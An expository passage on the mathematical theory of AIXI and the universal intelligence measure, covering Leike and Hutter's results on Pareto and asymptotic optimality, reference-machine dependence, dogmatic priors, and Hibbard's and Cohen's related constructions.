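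No computable policy has exactly AIXI's score, but some come as close as anyone likes. Leike and Hutter prove this with a lookup table. They choose a round $k$ late enough that all later rounds together carry less than a fraction ε of the discount weight. The table holds AIXI's action for every history that can occur in the first $k$ rounds, and after that the policy repeats one arbitrary action for ever. Since the two policies agree for $k$ rounds, their values in any environment differ by at most

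$$\frac{\Gamma_{k+1}}{\Gamma_1} < \varepsilon,$$

where $\Gamma_k$ is the total discount weight from round $k$ onwards. The scores are weighted averages of the values, so they differ by less than ε as well.

With a discount factor of 0.95, copying AIXI's actions for the first 90 rounds is enough to come within 0.01 of its score. If each round can bring one of three observations and one of two rewards, the table needs more than $10^{69}$ entries. The table is still finite, so some program contains it, but nobody can work out its entries because AIXI's actions are uncomputable. The argument also works for Legg and Hutter's undiscounted version, because AIXI's expected rewards then add up to at most 1, so the part it earns after round $k$ shrinks towards zero as $k$ grows.

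The same construction works for any policy, so computable policies come arbitrarily close to every achievable score. A policy can therefore have nearly the highest score and still be useless after round 90.

### Every policy is Pareto optimal

In his 2005 book, Hutter wrote that he expected AIXI to be "universally optimal". AIXI has the highest universal intelligence score, but this is weak support for his claim because the score and AIXI use the same weighted mixture of environments. Pareto optimality would be more convincing because it doesn't use weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one.

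Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Every environment has positive weight, so such a policy would have a higher score than AIXI, which is impossible because AIXI is defined to maximize that score.

Leike and Hutter proved that every other policy is Pareto optimal too. If a rival does better than a policy π in some environment, the two must choose different actions after some history that both can reach, since otherwise they would always receive the same rewards. Leike and Hutter use this history to construct a "buddy environment" for π. It first reproduces the history's observations and rewards. If the agent's next action is the one π would take, the environment gives a reward of 1 in every round from then on, and otherwise it gives 0. π receives more reward than the rival in this environment,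 so the rival does not do at least as well as π in every environment. The construction uses only one finite history and one action, so the buddy environment is computable even if π is not.

The trap version of the Two Coins Game is an environment of this kind for "always guess one", because it stops rewarding the counting policy once that policy switches to guessing 2. The counting policy did far better with two-headed coins, but because of the trap it does not Pareto-dominate "always guess one".

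Leike extended the proof to policies that choose actions at random. The buddy environment then rewards an action that π takes with a higher probability than the rival policy does. Leike and Hutter also observe that buddy environments need only finitely many internal states, so every policy still meets the criterion for much smaller classes of environments. The criterion therefore doesn't distinguish AIXI from an agent that always takes the same action.

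Hutter's second version, balanced Pareto optimality, compares the weighted sums of the values. Leike shows that a policy has this property exactly when it has the highest score.

### What AIXI learns, and what it never tries

AIXI does have a real guarantee about learning. Suppose an agent follows a policy π in the true environment μ, and $h_t$ is its history up to round $t$. Then, with probability 1,

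$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_t) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_t) \to 0.$$

The mixture's estimate of the agent's future reward converges to the true value because the true environment has positive weight, which limits its disadvantage in the mixture. This holds for any universal prior, so changing the reference machine can delay the convergence but cannot prevent it.

The guarantee covers only the policy that the agent follows. Suppose the game with the two tables continues forever, with a discount factor of 0.7 and the same 20% chance of two heads at the right table. Staying left has a value of 0.50. Trying the right table has a value of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.48, so an agent that plans as AIXI does, with these two candidates, stays left. The coins at the left table give no evidence about those at the right, so the agent makes the same choice every round and never goes right, even if every round there would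 pay $1. It correctly predicts its own income throughout, but its estimate for the right table stays at 20%.

Agents that seek information instead of reward do better at this. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter proved that such an agent also learns what its untried actions would lead to. But it has no reason to use that knowledge to get reward, so the problem is how to design an agent that seeks both.

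### Optimal in the long run

Asymptotic optimality requires an agent to act as well as possible eventually, in every computable environment. The relevant quantity is the shortfall

$$V^{*}_{\mu}(h_t) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_t),$$

where $V^{*}_{\mu}$ is the value of the best policy for someone who knows the environment. In the strong form of the criterion, the shortfall itself goes to zero with probability 1. In the weak form, its average over all rounds so far goes to zero. Neither form uses weights, so whether a policy meets the criterion does not depend on the examiner's choice of reference machine.

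Orseau proved that AIXI fails both forms. Leike presents the argument with an environment in which the agent can rest, for a reward of 1/2 per round, or go on an expedition. An expedition gives no reward for almost the agent's whole planning horizon, and then leads back to the start. If AIXI went on infinitely many expeditions, the true value of its policy would be close to zero at the start of each late expedition. Because AIXI learns the value of its own policy, its estimate would have to be close to zero too.

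But the environment is deterministic and the history never contradicts it, so its weight never falls below the initial $w_\mu$. Resting for ever is worth 1/2 there, so AIXI's estimate for its best plan is always at least $w_\mu/2$. This is a contradiction, so AIXI must give up expeditions after some round. A second environment is identical up to that round, but afterwards pays 1 in every round to an agent that chooses the expedition. AIXI goes on resting there, with a shortfall of 1/2 for ever. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". It occurs under every universal prior, so no choice of reference machine removes it.

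Lattimore and Hutter showed in 2011 that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Suppose, in the two-table example, that the right table starts with two-tailed coins. In one environment nobody ever replaces them, and for each round there is another environment in which somebody replaces them with two-headed coins in that round. An agent that stops checking the right table will miss the replacement in some of these environments. An agent that keeps checking loses $0.50 on average each time if the replacement never comes. With a discount factor of 0.95, its shortfall is at least 0.025 whenever it checks, so the shortfall does not converge to zero. The average shortfall can still converge to zero, for example if the agent checks in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

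The theorem ruling out the strong form does not cover policies that choose at random, though Leike and Hutter listed that form as impossible. Such a policy can keep checking forever, with a probability that shrinks towards zero. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) introduces such an agent, Inq, which is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments as long as the distance it plans ahead stays within a fixed limit. It is not known whether any agent can achieve this without such a limit.

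Simple exploration schedules are not enough in general. For example, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) note in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent that explores in round $t$ with probability $1/t$ can miss features of the environment that become visible only at exponentially growing intervals.

Lattimore's agent BayesExp, which attains the weak form, therefore explores according to how much there is to learn. It calculates how far it expects its weights to shift if it explores for its whole planning horizon. If the expected shift is above a threshold, it explores for that long, choosing the actions it expects to learn most from. Otherwise it acts as AIXI would for one round and then calculates again. The threshold falls slowly towards zero, but if the prior has finite entropy there is only a finite amount to learn, so the agent explores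 less and less often.

BayesExp's guarantee requires the planning horizon to grow more slowly than the agent's age. The $1/i^2$ discount that Legg and Hutter considered fails this condition. Under that discount, no deterministic policy can attain even the weak form, because each exploration lasts a fixed fraction of the agent's age.

Leike proved a similar result for Thompson sampling. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current weights, follows the best policy for that environment over a planning horizon, and then draws again. Its expected shortfall goes to zero for any discount.

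An agent with this kind of guarantee can still lose a lot of reward. In an example based on one of Leike's, a player has 101 slot machines and 100 rounds. One machine is known to pay $0.99 every time. Exactly one of the others pays $1 and the rest pay nothing, but the player does not know which one pays. An agent that maximises expected reward stays with the known machine and loses a total of $1 compared with a player who knows which machine pays $1. Thompson sampling tries about 50 of the other machines on average before it finds the right one, and loses about $50. Losses over any finite number of rounds do not affect asymptotic optimality. A discounted score has the opposite fault, since late rewards hardly affect it.

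### When exploration is fatal

The shortfall compares an agent with the best policy from its present position. If the agent has fallen into a trap that gives no reward and has no exit, the best policy also gets no reward, so the shortfall is zero and the agent counts as optimal. Leike and Hutter raise this as an objection to the weak form. They add that BayesExp has to take actions that, by its own estimates, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An asymptotically optimal agent cannot leave a trap unexplored, because it might contain a large reward.

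No learner can avoid traps in every environment. Suppose one of two actions leads to heaven and the other to hell, and the agent doesn't know which. Whichever it takes first, there is an environment in which it loses everything. Leike therefore considers environments where an agent can recover, meaning that early mistakes have less and less effect on the value it can still obtain. For suitable discounts, if an agent's expected shortfall goes to zero in such an environment, so does its average loss per round compared with the best policy. Much of reinforcement learning theory makes the stronger assumption that an agent can get from any state to any other.

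Cohen and colleagues proved a result without such an assumption. For any event that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent might bring about, with probability 1 the event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, after some time, the agent has no more recognisable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability. The theorem requires that the true environment never let the agent's value approach the maximum of 1, because an agent with nearly the maximum has no reason to keep exploring.

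The proof relies on the fact that such an agent must keep trying everything, because some computable environment always fits what it has seen so far and richly rewards a plan it has neglected. Suppose the event is the agent's own destruction, and one plan has a 1% chance of causing it on each attempt. The agent then has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 attempts, and it can survive forever only if it eventually stops getting opportunities to try that plan.

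Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if it is unable to destroy itself. This would mean a drastic loss of ability for a person or an autopilot, though not for a chess program. They point out that mental hospitals treat even a pen as a means of self-destruction. They deliberately leave "destroyed" undefined because the theorem holds for any definition, such as all future rewards being zero.

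The theorem gives no timescale, so an agent might do useful work for a very long time before the disaster. It also applies only to agents that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. Even so, the theorem is a strong reason not to make asymptotic optimality a design goal. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor who can choose actions on its behalf. Mentee defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers goes to zero. In a simple simulated environment with irreversible mistakes and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents.

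The theorem does not apply to AIXI, because AIXI is not asymptotically optimal. It can avoid a dangerous action forever if the action's expected reward is too low. Whether it does so depends on the weights in its prior, so a poor prior can make it too cautious or not cautious enough.

### The claim that remains

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI has no remaining optimality property that is both nontrivial and independent of the reference machine. Pareto optimality is trivial, AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, and its predictions converge under every policy. AIXI still has the highest intelligence score, but only if the agent and the examiner use the same universal mixture. With a dogmatic prior, AIXI may follow a policy that the examiner ranks near the bottom.

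The game with the two tables shows the effect. AIXI's reference machine has a 3-bit program for two tails and a 5-bit program for two heads. Over three rounds, AIXI stays at the left table and earns $1.50, the highest expected total under its weights. An examiner whose reference machine swaps the two lengths considers two heads 80% likely. Under the examiner's weights, the best plan is to try the right table first, which earns $2.60 on average, while AIXI's plan still earns $1.50.

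## Why the invariance theorem does not protect the score

Such disagreements can be large despite the invariance theorem. The theorem limits the difference in any program's length between two reference machines to a fixed number of bits, but each bit of difference halves or doubles an environment's weight.

### From bits to scores

Suppose that the complexities on machines $U$ and $U'$ differ by at most $c$ bits for every environment. Then $U'$ gives each environment at least $2^{-c}$ times the weight that $U$ gives it, and at most $2^{c}$ times. A policy's value in an environment is never negative and does not depend on the machine, so the same limits apply to the whole sum:

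$$2^{-c}\,\Upsilon_U(\pi) \;\le\; \Upsilon_{U'}(\pi) \;\le\; 2^{c}\,\Upsilon_U(\pi).$$

With $c = 10$ the factor is 1,024. If a policy scores 0.5 on one machine, the theorem guarantees only a score of at least about 0.0005 on the other. The upper limit is 512, which is useless because no score exceeds 1. A compiler constant of ten bits is also optimistic. Even a 100-byte interpreter, tiny by ordinary standards, has 800 bits, and with $c = 800$ the guaranteed minimum is roughly $10^{-241}$. *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy and Local Estimations* (2016) warns that in practice the constant can be arbitrarily large.

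The theorem protects rankings even less than it protects scores. Changing the reference machine may shrink one policy's score by a factor of $2^c$ and raise another's by the same factor, so their order is guaranteed only if one scores more than $2^{2c}$ times as much as the other. With $c = 10$, that factor is about a million. The counting policy's eightfold lead in the three coin games would be guaranteed only if $c$ were at most one bit.

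Changing the reference machine can reverse the ranking of two policies, even with only two environments. Policy P earns 1 in environment A and 0 in environment B, and policy Q earns 0 in A and 1 in B. On the first machine, the shortest program for A is 2 bits long and the shortest for B is 5 bits. On the second machine, A takes 5 bits and B takes 2. Environments with shorter programs get more weight, so P scores higher on the first machine and Q scores higher on the second.

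| | Weight of A | Weight of B | Score of P | Score of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First machine | 1/4 | 1/32 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Second machine | 1/32 | 1/4 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

If P and Q do equally well everywhere else, the other environments cannot undo the swap. No complexity changes by more than three bits, so the machines satisfy the inequality with $c = 3$. Exchanging the two programs on the first machine produces the second, as long as A has no other program shorter than 5 bits.

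The theorem's constant becomes negligible for long enough strings, but the score depends mostly on simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) argues that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, while performance in the few others determines the score almost completely. This is slightly overstated for some machines. With the four-bit characters that Hernández-Orallo considered, about a fifth of the weight would lie beyond 100 bits. Even so, a shift of ten bits is large compared with the complexity of the environments that carry the most weight.

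### Mistakes in prediction and mistakes in action

The same constant does little harm when the task is to predict a sequence. The probabilities that two universal machines give to any string differ by at most a fixed factor, however long the string. *Realism about the external world* (2026) calls this surprisingly strong and contrasts it with a fair and an almost fair coin. If the almost fair coin lands heads 51% of the time, a run of 350 heads is about a thousand times as probable with it as with the fair coin, and the factor keeps growing with the run. Researchers in algorithmic information theory have therefore treated the choice of machine as largely insignificant and proved theorems that hold for all universal machines.

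To see how much the constant can worsen a predictor's performance, suppose the true sequence is binary and has complexity $K$, and the predictor always chooses the digit to which its universal mixture assigns the higher probability.

1. The mixture gives the true sequence a weight of at least $2^{-K}$, so the probability it gives to the first $n$ digits never falls below $2^{-K}$.
2. That probability is the product of the probabilities the mixture gave to each correct digit in turn.
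3. Whenever the predictor is wrong, the correct digit had a probability of at most 1/2. After $m$ errors the product is at most $2^{-m}$.
4. So $2^{-m}$ is at least $2^{-K}$, and $m$ is at most $K$.

Changing the machine raises $K$ by at most $c$. With $c = 10$, the limit on errors over an endless sequence rises by at most ten. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* also covers sequences that involve chance. It shows that the number of errors is finite whenever a predictor that knows the true probabilities would make finitely many.

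Prediction also depends somewhat on the reference machine. Leike and Hutter note that if a machine has no program shorter than $m$ bits, there is no guarantee of fewer than $m$ errors, which may be too many for someone who needs good predictions next week. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) reports that the existing literature describes Solomonoff's method as highly dependent on the machine. It cites Leike and Hutter's paper for this, among other works, but the failures they describe are those of agents that act, and they say that any universal machine will do for prediction.

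A predictor recovers from a bad start because it sees the next digit whatever it predicted, but an agent's actions affect what it sees as well as what it earns. In the endless game with two tables and a discount factor of 0.7, the agent thought the coins at the right table were only 20% likely to have two heads, so it stayed at the left table for ever, earning $0.50 a round. The program for two heads was 5 bits long and the program for two tails was 3 bits long. Swapping these lengths raises the probability of two heads to 80%, and trying the right table is then worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.87, against 0.50 for staying left. The agent therefore goes right in the first round. If the coins there do have two heads, it earns $1 a round from then on, so a two-bit change in the length of each program has doubled its income.

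Suppose the player can see the coins at both tables, wherever it sits. The agent with the unfavourable machine still starts on the left, but it corrects its beliefs after one look at the right table and moves there in round 2. Its bad prior costs it $0.50 in total. In the original game, the bad prior also keeps the agent from seeing the evidence that would correct its beliefs. Leike and Hutter write that AIXI keeps the bias of its prior indefinitely, and Leike concludes that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI.

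Some actions are also irreversible. A predictor can afford ten errors, but an agent whose first action leads to hell loses everything with one.

The score is even less open to correction than the agent, because it averages values using the examiner's initial weights, which never change in response to evidence. Two examiners with different reference machines who watched the same computable sequence would come to agree about the next digit, but they could still disagree forever about which of two policies is more intelligent.

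### What Legg and Hutter said in 2007

Legg and Hutter knew of the problem. They based the score on computation because every proposed model of computation has turned out to be equally powerful, so the concept does not seem to belong to any culture or species. Under the heading "Unbiased", however, they admit that they have "not entirely removed the problem". Changing the reference machine changes the weights by at most a multiplicative constant, which gives some protection, but it can still change the relative intelligence of agents.

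Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the complexity of the reference machine, for example by its number of internal states and tape symbols. They expected that switching from one simple machine to another would have a minor effect on the scores of highly intelligent agents that cope with many kinds of environment. They also wrote that the order of their simple agents was "not particularly sensitive to natural choices of reference machine", but they proved neither claim.

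The second claim is plausible for at least one pair of agents. The coin tosser beats the table learner by 0.036 in "alternate", and the table learner wins by 0.075 in the environment that always rewards up. On these two environments alone, the coin tosser comes out ahead only if the program for "alternate" is at least two bits shorter than the program for the other environment. A reference machine with that property would be odd, since "alternate" has to compare two actions and the other environment only has to check one. But this comparison leaves out infinitely many environments, and it relies on a judgment about which machines are odd that is not part of the formula.

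The claim about capable agents is harder to assess. An agent that did well in every environment would score well on every machine, but no such agent exists, because every policy does badly in some computable environment. The claim therefore holds only if simple machines give such environments little weight. Legg and Hutter may be right that they do, but the invariance theorem does not prove it.

A few lines later, Legg and Hutter list the measure as objective because it "does not depend on any subjective criteria". When they compare tests of intelligence, they explain that an objective test does not rely on subjective assessments such as the opinions of human judges. The measure is objective in that narrow sense, because once the reference machine is fixed, nobody's opinion of the agent enters the calculation. But someone still has to choose the machine, and two people who choose differently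 may rank the same agents in opposite orders.

### Hibbard's argument for a constraint

Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison thought that a restriction on the machine was a necessity, where Legg and Hutter had offered it as an option. In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2009), he proved that for any environment μ and any small number ε there is a universal machine on which every policy satisfies

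$$\tfrac{1}{2}V^{\pi}_{\mu} \;\le\; \Upsilon(\pi) \;<\; \tfrac{1}{2}V^{\pi}_{\mu} + \varepsilon.$$

On such a machine, the score is little more than half the policy's value in the one chosen environment.

The construction modifies an ordinary universal machine so that the one-bit program "1" runs μ. If a program begins with eleven zeros, the new machine runs the rest as the old machine would. Programs that begin with one to ten zeros and then a 1 never halt. The environment μ therefore has a weight of 1/2. Every other environment needs a program eleven bits longer than before, so all the others together weigh at most 1/2048. Adding more zeros would make their share arbitrarily small. The new machine is still universal, because it can run every program the old one could.

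If μ is chess, a program that always wins scores at least 0.5. An agent that never wins scores at most 0.0005, even if it excels at everything else. Deep Blue, which Legg and Hutter ranked near the bottom, would be close to the top on this machine. The invariance theorem still holds, but if chess took 1,000 bits on the old machine and takes 1 bit on this one, the theorem's constant is at least 999 bits.

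Limiting the complexity of the machine would exclude this example, since the machine's rules must include the rules of chess. It would be less effective against someone who favoured a very simple environment. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) suggests that the dependence on the machine could be useful. It argues that there are many kinds of intelligence, and that an examiner could measure chess intelligence by choosing a machine on which chess-related environments are easy to program. That is a reasonable use of the formula, but it gives up the single definition that Legg and Hutter wanted.

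Hibbard used a version of the no-free-lunch theorem to show that weighting environments equally also fails as a way to avoid favouritism. His environments are finite-state machines, in which the current state and the agent's action determine the next state, the observation and the reward. He assumed that no state recurs and that all machines with the same number of states have the same weight and discount rewards over time in the same way. Under these assumptions, every agent has the same measured intelligence, equal to the average of the possible rewards, which is 1/2 if rewards are 0 or 1.

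The proof is in the extended version of Hibbard's paper, from December 2008. For any state and action, each machine that gives a reward of 1 for that action in that state has a counterpart that gives 0 and is otherwise identical. Since the state cannot have occurred before, the agent reaches it with the same experience of both machines and so acts the same way in both. Each reward therefore occurs equally often across all the machines, whatever the agent does.

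Where Edmonds saw proof that universal intelligence is impossible, Hibbard concluded that a useful measure must weight environments so that agents can predict the future from the past. He accepted that weighting by program length does this, because agents can more easily learn environments with short programs. But his first result shows that, on an arbitrary reference machine, this weighting can also reduce the measure to a single task. He proposed using an ordinary programming language with numerical operations as the reference machine, which would give more weight to environments that resemble the physical world.

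Legg later accepted much of this. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) agreed that no universal machine is canonical, that the choice matters for limited agents, and that in the worst case it can cause the serious problems Hibbard described. With a fairly natural machine and typical learning algorithms, they expected the choice to matter, but not enough to rule out a useful test. They made an exception for very powerful agents such as AIXI, which they said would score highly on any machine if allowed to train on sample environments before the test.

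Legg and Hutter's formula includes no such training, and without it the exception fails. Hibbard's extended version describes an environment with a table of everything AIXI might do in its first $n$ rounds. The environment gives AIXI a reward of 0 in each of those rounds and gives some other agent a reward of 1. If the first $n$ rounds carry most of the weight over time, an examiner can choose a reference machine that favours this environment, and the other agent may then score higher than an AIXI built on a different machine.

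## Reference machines that reverse the ranking

Hibbard's machine gives one chosen environment half of the total weight. Leike and Hutter start from a lemma that allows the chosen environment any share below 100%. The lemma lets them choose reference machines that put AIXI near the bottom of the scale and almost any other policy near the top.

### A lemma and a seven-bit machine

Take a universal mixture ξ and any environment ρ in the class, and combine them using two fractions $q$ and $q'$:

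$$\xi' = q\,\xi + q'\rho, \qquad q > 0,\quad q' \ge 0,\quad q + q' \le 1.$$

The lemma states that ξ′ is also a universal mixture. A universal prior must give every environment a positive weight, and the weights must sum to at most 1. Multiplying all the old weights by $q$ keeps them positive, and the total is still at most 1 after adding $q'$ to the weight of ρ. The definition allows $q$ to be a millionth.

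A small change to an ordinary reference machine $U$ has this effect. If the first seven bits of a program are all 1s, the new machine $U'$ runs the rest of the program on $U$. Otherwise it simulates ρ, using the later bits as coin tosses if ρ involves chance. $U'$ is still universal, because it can run every program of $U$ with seven extra bits in front. But a program generated by fair coin tosses starts with seven 1s only once in 128 tries, so ρ gets 127/128 of the weight, or just over 99%, and the whole of the old mixture gets 1/128. With twenty 1s, the old mixture would get about a millionth.

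A policy's score on the new machine is

$$\Upsilon_{U'}(\pi) = \tfrac{127}{128}\,V^{\pi}_{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{128}\,\Upsilon_{U}(\pi).$$

If ρ is heaven, which gives a reward of 1 in every round whatever the agent does, every policy scores at least 0.992. If ρ is hell, every policy scores at most 0.008. In both cases the ranking is the same as on $U$, since the first term is equal for all policies and the second is the old score divided by 128. ρ can change the ranking only if some policies earn more reward in it than others.

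### Heaven or hell on the first move

Suppose that ρ gives a reward of 0 for ever if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and 1 for ever otherwise. AIXI's value in ρ is 0, so its score on $U'$ is 1/128 of its old score, the largest fall that seven extra bits allow. Every policy with a different first action scores at least 0.992, including policies that repeat one action for ever. Leike and Hutter state the general result that, for any small number ε, some universal mixture gives AIXI a score of at most ε while the best policies score at least 1 − ε.

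AIXI in this example plans with the old machine $U$. An AIXI built on $U'$ would avoid the fatal action and rank first. Hibbard's example, in which another agent could overtake AIXI, used a table of everything AIXI might do over many rounds, but this one needs only a single action. It works even though AIXI's actions are uncomputable. If the only actions are left and right, there are two candidates for ρ, both with very short programs, and one of them ruins AIXI even if nobody can work out which.

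The construction works against any policy with a definite first action. It also leaves a gap between 0.008 and 0.992 in which no such policy scores. Leike points out that policies that choose at random can fill gaps of this kind. If there are two actions, for example, an agent that tosses a fair coin for its first move scores about 0.5.

An examiner can have an innocent reason for giving one environment most of the weight. Hibbard remarks in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, since agents that start with knowledge of our world do better in it. An examiner who cared mainly about driving could choose a reference machine that ranks Google's self-driving software above AIXI.

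### Paying for obedience

A particular policy π moves up the ranking if ρ gives a reward of 1 in every round as long as all the agent's actions so far match those of π, and 0 forever after the first mismatch. The policy must be computable because the program for ρ has to run it to check the actions. On the seven-bit machine, π then scores at least 0.992, even if it is "always guess one" from the Two Coins Game or a policy of doing nothing.

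Other policies lose more the earlier they depart from π. With a discount factor of 0.95, a policy that departs in round 10 has collected nine rewards, which carry 37% of the discount weight, so it scores at most 0.375. A policy that departs in round 100 has collected more than 99% of the discounted reward available in ρ, so it scores at least 0.986. It may outscore π by doing better in the old mixture, which still has 1/128 of the weight, so the construction guarantees π a score near 1 but not the highest score.

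### A threat that no evidence can refute

These examples change the examiner's machine. One can instead change AIXI's machine to make AIXI follow a bad policy. Building AIXI on the machine that rewards obeying π would make it follow π at first, because it would assign over 99% probability to receiving 1 in every round. But the first reward other than 1 would refute the environment that rewards obedience and reduce its weight to zero, and AIXI would then plan with the original mixture.

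Leike and Hutter avoid this by using an environment ν that imitates the old mixture. As long as the agent follows π, ν produces observations and rewards with the same probabilities as ξ. After the first departure from π, ν gives zero reward forever. They call a universal prior that puts heavy weight on ν a dogmatic prior, because the threat of zero reward makes AIXI conform to π as if to an ideology. Nothing the agent sees while following π can count against ν, since ξ assigns it the same probability. AIXI could test the threat only by departing from π, which it considers almost certainly disastrous.

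The seven-bit machine can do this as well. If a program starts with seven 1s, the machine runs the rest on $U$, as before. Otherwise, it runs the bits after the first 0 on $U$, but compares each action with π and prints only zero rewards after the first mismatch. Every program of $U$ now has a version that behaves the same and is seven bits longer, and a version with a trap that can be as little as one bit longer.

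In the game with two tables and ten rounds, AIXI's best plan was to try the right table once, for an expected total of $5.60, against $5.00 for staying left. Suppose AIXI instead has a dogmatic prior for "always go left", which puts a weight of 127/128 on the trap. The expected total for trying the right table is then about $0.04, so AIXI stays left. An 11% chance of the trap would be enough to keep it there.

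The general proof compares two actions after a history $h$ in which the agent has always followed π. Let α be the action π takes next and β any other action.

1. ν and ξ gave $h$ the same probability, so the evidence has not changed their shares. They are still 127/128 and 1/128.
2. If the agent takes α and continues with π, both environments promise the same future reward, $V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)$.
3. If it takes β, ν pays nothing. ξ pays at most 1, so β is worth at most 1/128.
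4. Therefore, if $V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)$ is greater than 1/128, α is better than every other action.

For an arbitrary threshold ε, Leike and Hutter give ν a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2. The weights add up to less than 1, which the definition allows, and only their ratio matters. Writing $V^*$ for the value of the best policy, the comparison becomes

$$V^{*}_{\xi'}(h\beta) \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} \;<\; \varepsilon \;<\; V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h) \;\le\; V^{*}_{\xi'}(h\alpha).$$

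The theorem requires the expected future reward from following π to be above ε, because an agent that expects almost no reward from following π has little to lose by deviating. AIXI's estimate of what its own policy will earn converges to the true value. In the long run, the threat therefore still holds if π keeps earning clearly more than ε, but if π's rewards dwindle to nothing, the estimate eventually falls below ε and AIXI may deviate.

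### How low AIXI can score

A small enough threshold ε makes AIXI follow π for any chosen number of rounds $k$. There are only finitely many histories of up to $k$ rounds, and after each of them π's expected future reward under the old mixture is positive. Leike and Hutter set ε below the smallest of these expected rewards, so AIXI follows π through all $k$ rounds whatever happens. With a discount factor of 0.95 and $k = 90$, AIXI's value is then within 0.01 of π's value in every environment, even an uncomputable one. However, the smallest expected reward may be tiny, and a smaller ε requires a more extreme reference machine, because each halving of ε adds another 1 to the string that must precede the old machine's programs.

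To make AIXI score as low as possible, Leike and Hutter need it to follow the worst policy on the examiner's machine. This is the policy of an agent that minimises expected reward, whereas AIXI maximises it. Scoring as low as this agent is as hard as scoring as high as AIXI, because replacing each reward $r$ with $1 - r$ turns one task into the other. The minimum score is above zero because even the worst policy receives reward in heaven.

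The reward minimiser is uncomputable, but some finite lookup table scores within ε/2 of it. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI's score differ from the table's by less than ε/2. The resulting AIXI scores within ε of the lowest possible score, although the examiner's machine has not changed. It still maximises expected reward under a universal mixture, so it satisfies the definition of AIXI.

### Right one time in three

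Leike and Hutter also apply the dogmatic prior to sequence prediction. An agent guesses each bit before seeing it and gets a reward of 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose π guesses every third bit correctly and the rest wrongly. Its average reward of 1/3 is well above a small ε, so an AIXI with a dogmatic prior for π also gets a third of the bits right, fewer than the half that an agent guessing by coin toss gets on average.

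In time, AIXI correctly expects two out of three of its guesses to be wrong, but it still makes them because it expects any other guess to lead to hell.

The threat fails if the agent cares only about the next reward. Such an agent gains almost nothing by obeying π when it expects π's guess to be wrong, so even a small chance that the trap is not real makes the other guess more attractive. When the agent tries that guess and receives a reward, it has refuted ν for good. An agent that looks three or more rounds ahead can always expect a reward from one of π's correct guesses, so it always has something to lose by disobeying. Leike and Hutter cite Hutter's earlier proof that AIXI succeeds at sequence prediction with a horizon of one round.

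A dogmatic prior can also keep AIXI at any slot machine with an expected payout above zero, or in any maze loop that provides some reward. Other agents that average over possible environments are vulnerable too if some of those environments allow irreversible mistakes. But an agent eventually acts optimally under any prior if it considers only a certain class of environments in which it can always get from any state to any other, and if it looks further ahead as it ages.

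Legg and Veness relied on training AIXI in sample environments. This training would probably help against the environment that punishes AIXI's first action, since after enough failures AIXI would have little reason not to try something else. It would not help an AIXI with a dogmatic prior if π earned a moderate reward in the samples, because AIXI would follow π throughout the training and learn nothing about the alternatives.

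### Making every action equally good

Leike and Hutter's indifference prior makes every policy optimal for agents with a finite lifetime, meaning that rewards after some round $m$ don't count. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. The new machine reads the first $m$ bits of each program as a key. In round $t$, it flips the agent's action if bit $t$ of the key is 1 and leaves it unchanged if the bit is 0. It then passes the result to the old machine, which runs the rest of the program.

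When coin tosses supply the program, they also supply the key, so the old machine receives 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the agent does in a given round. The agent may work out earlier bits of the key from what it has seen, but those bits don't help it predict later ones. No policy can therefore influence the agent's expected reward, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

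In the game with two tables, a key would determine in each round whether the player gets the chosen table or the other one. Every policy would then have an expected total of $3.50 over ten rounds, the same as choosing tables by coin toss in the original game. With more than two actions, the machine can number them from 0 and add the key's number to the agent's, returning to 0 after the highest number.

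Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural because its shortest program is longer than the agent's lifetime. The machine also has to be built for that lifetime. If the agent lives longer than $m$ rounds, the key runs out and the agent's later actions have their normal effects.

Leike adds a machine that gives the same outputs as the original but still disables AIXItl, an agent that has to prove that a program never overestimates its own reward before running it. Before the new machine answers in round $k$, it spends $k$ steps looking for a contradiction in arithmetic. If it found one, it would output an impossibly high value. Assuming that arithmetic is consistent, this never happens, and the machine behaves exactly like the old one. But by Gödel's theorem, arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so AIXItl cannot rule out the impossible value and therefore cannot verify any program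 to run.

### What "nearly arbitrary" means

Each of the theorems about scores and optimal policies holds something fixed and then chooses a universal mixture to suit it.

| Held fixed | Chosen to suit it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The examiner's mixture | AIXI's mixture | AIXI scores within ε of the lowest possible score |
| AIXI's policy | The examiner's mixture | AIXI scores at most ε, and the best policies at least 1 − ε |
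| Any computable policy | The examiner's mixture | The policy scores within ε of the highest possible score |
| Any computable policy and a finite lifetime | AIXI's mixture | AIXI must follow the policy for its whole life |
| A finite lifetime | One mixture for AIXI and the examiner | All policies have the same score |

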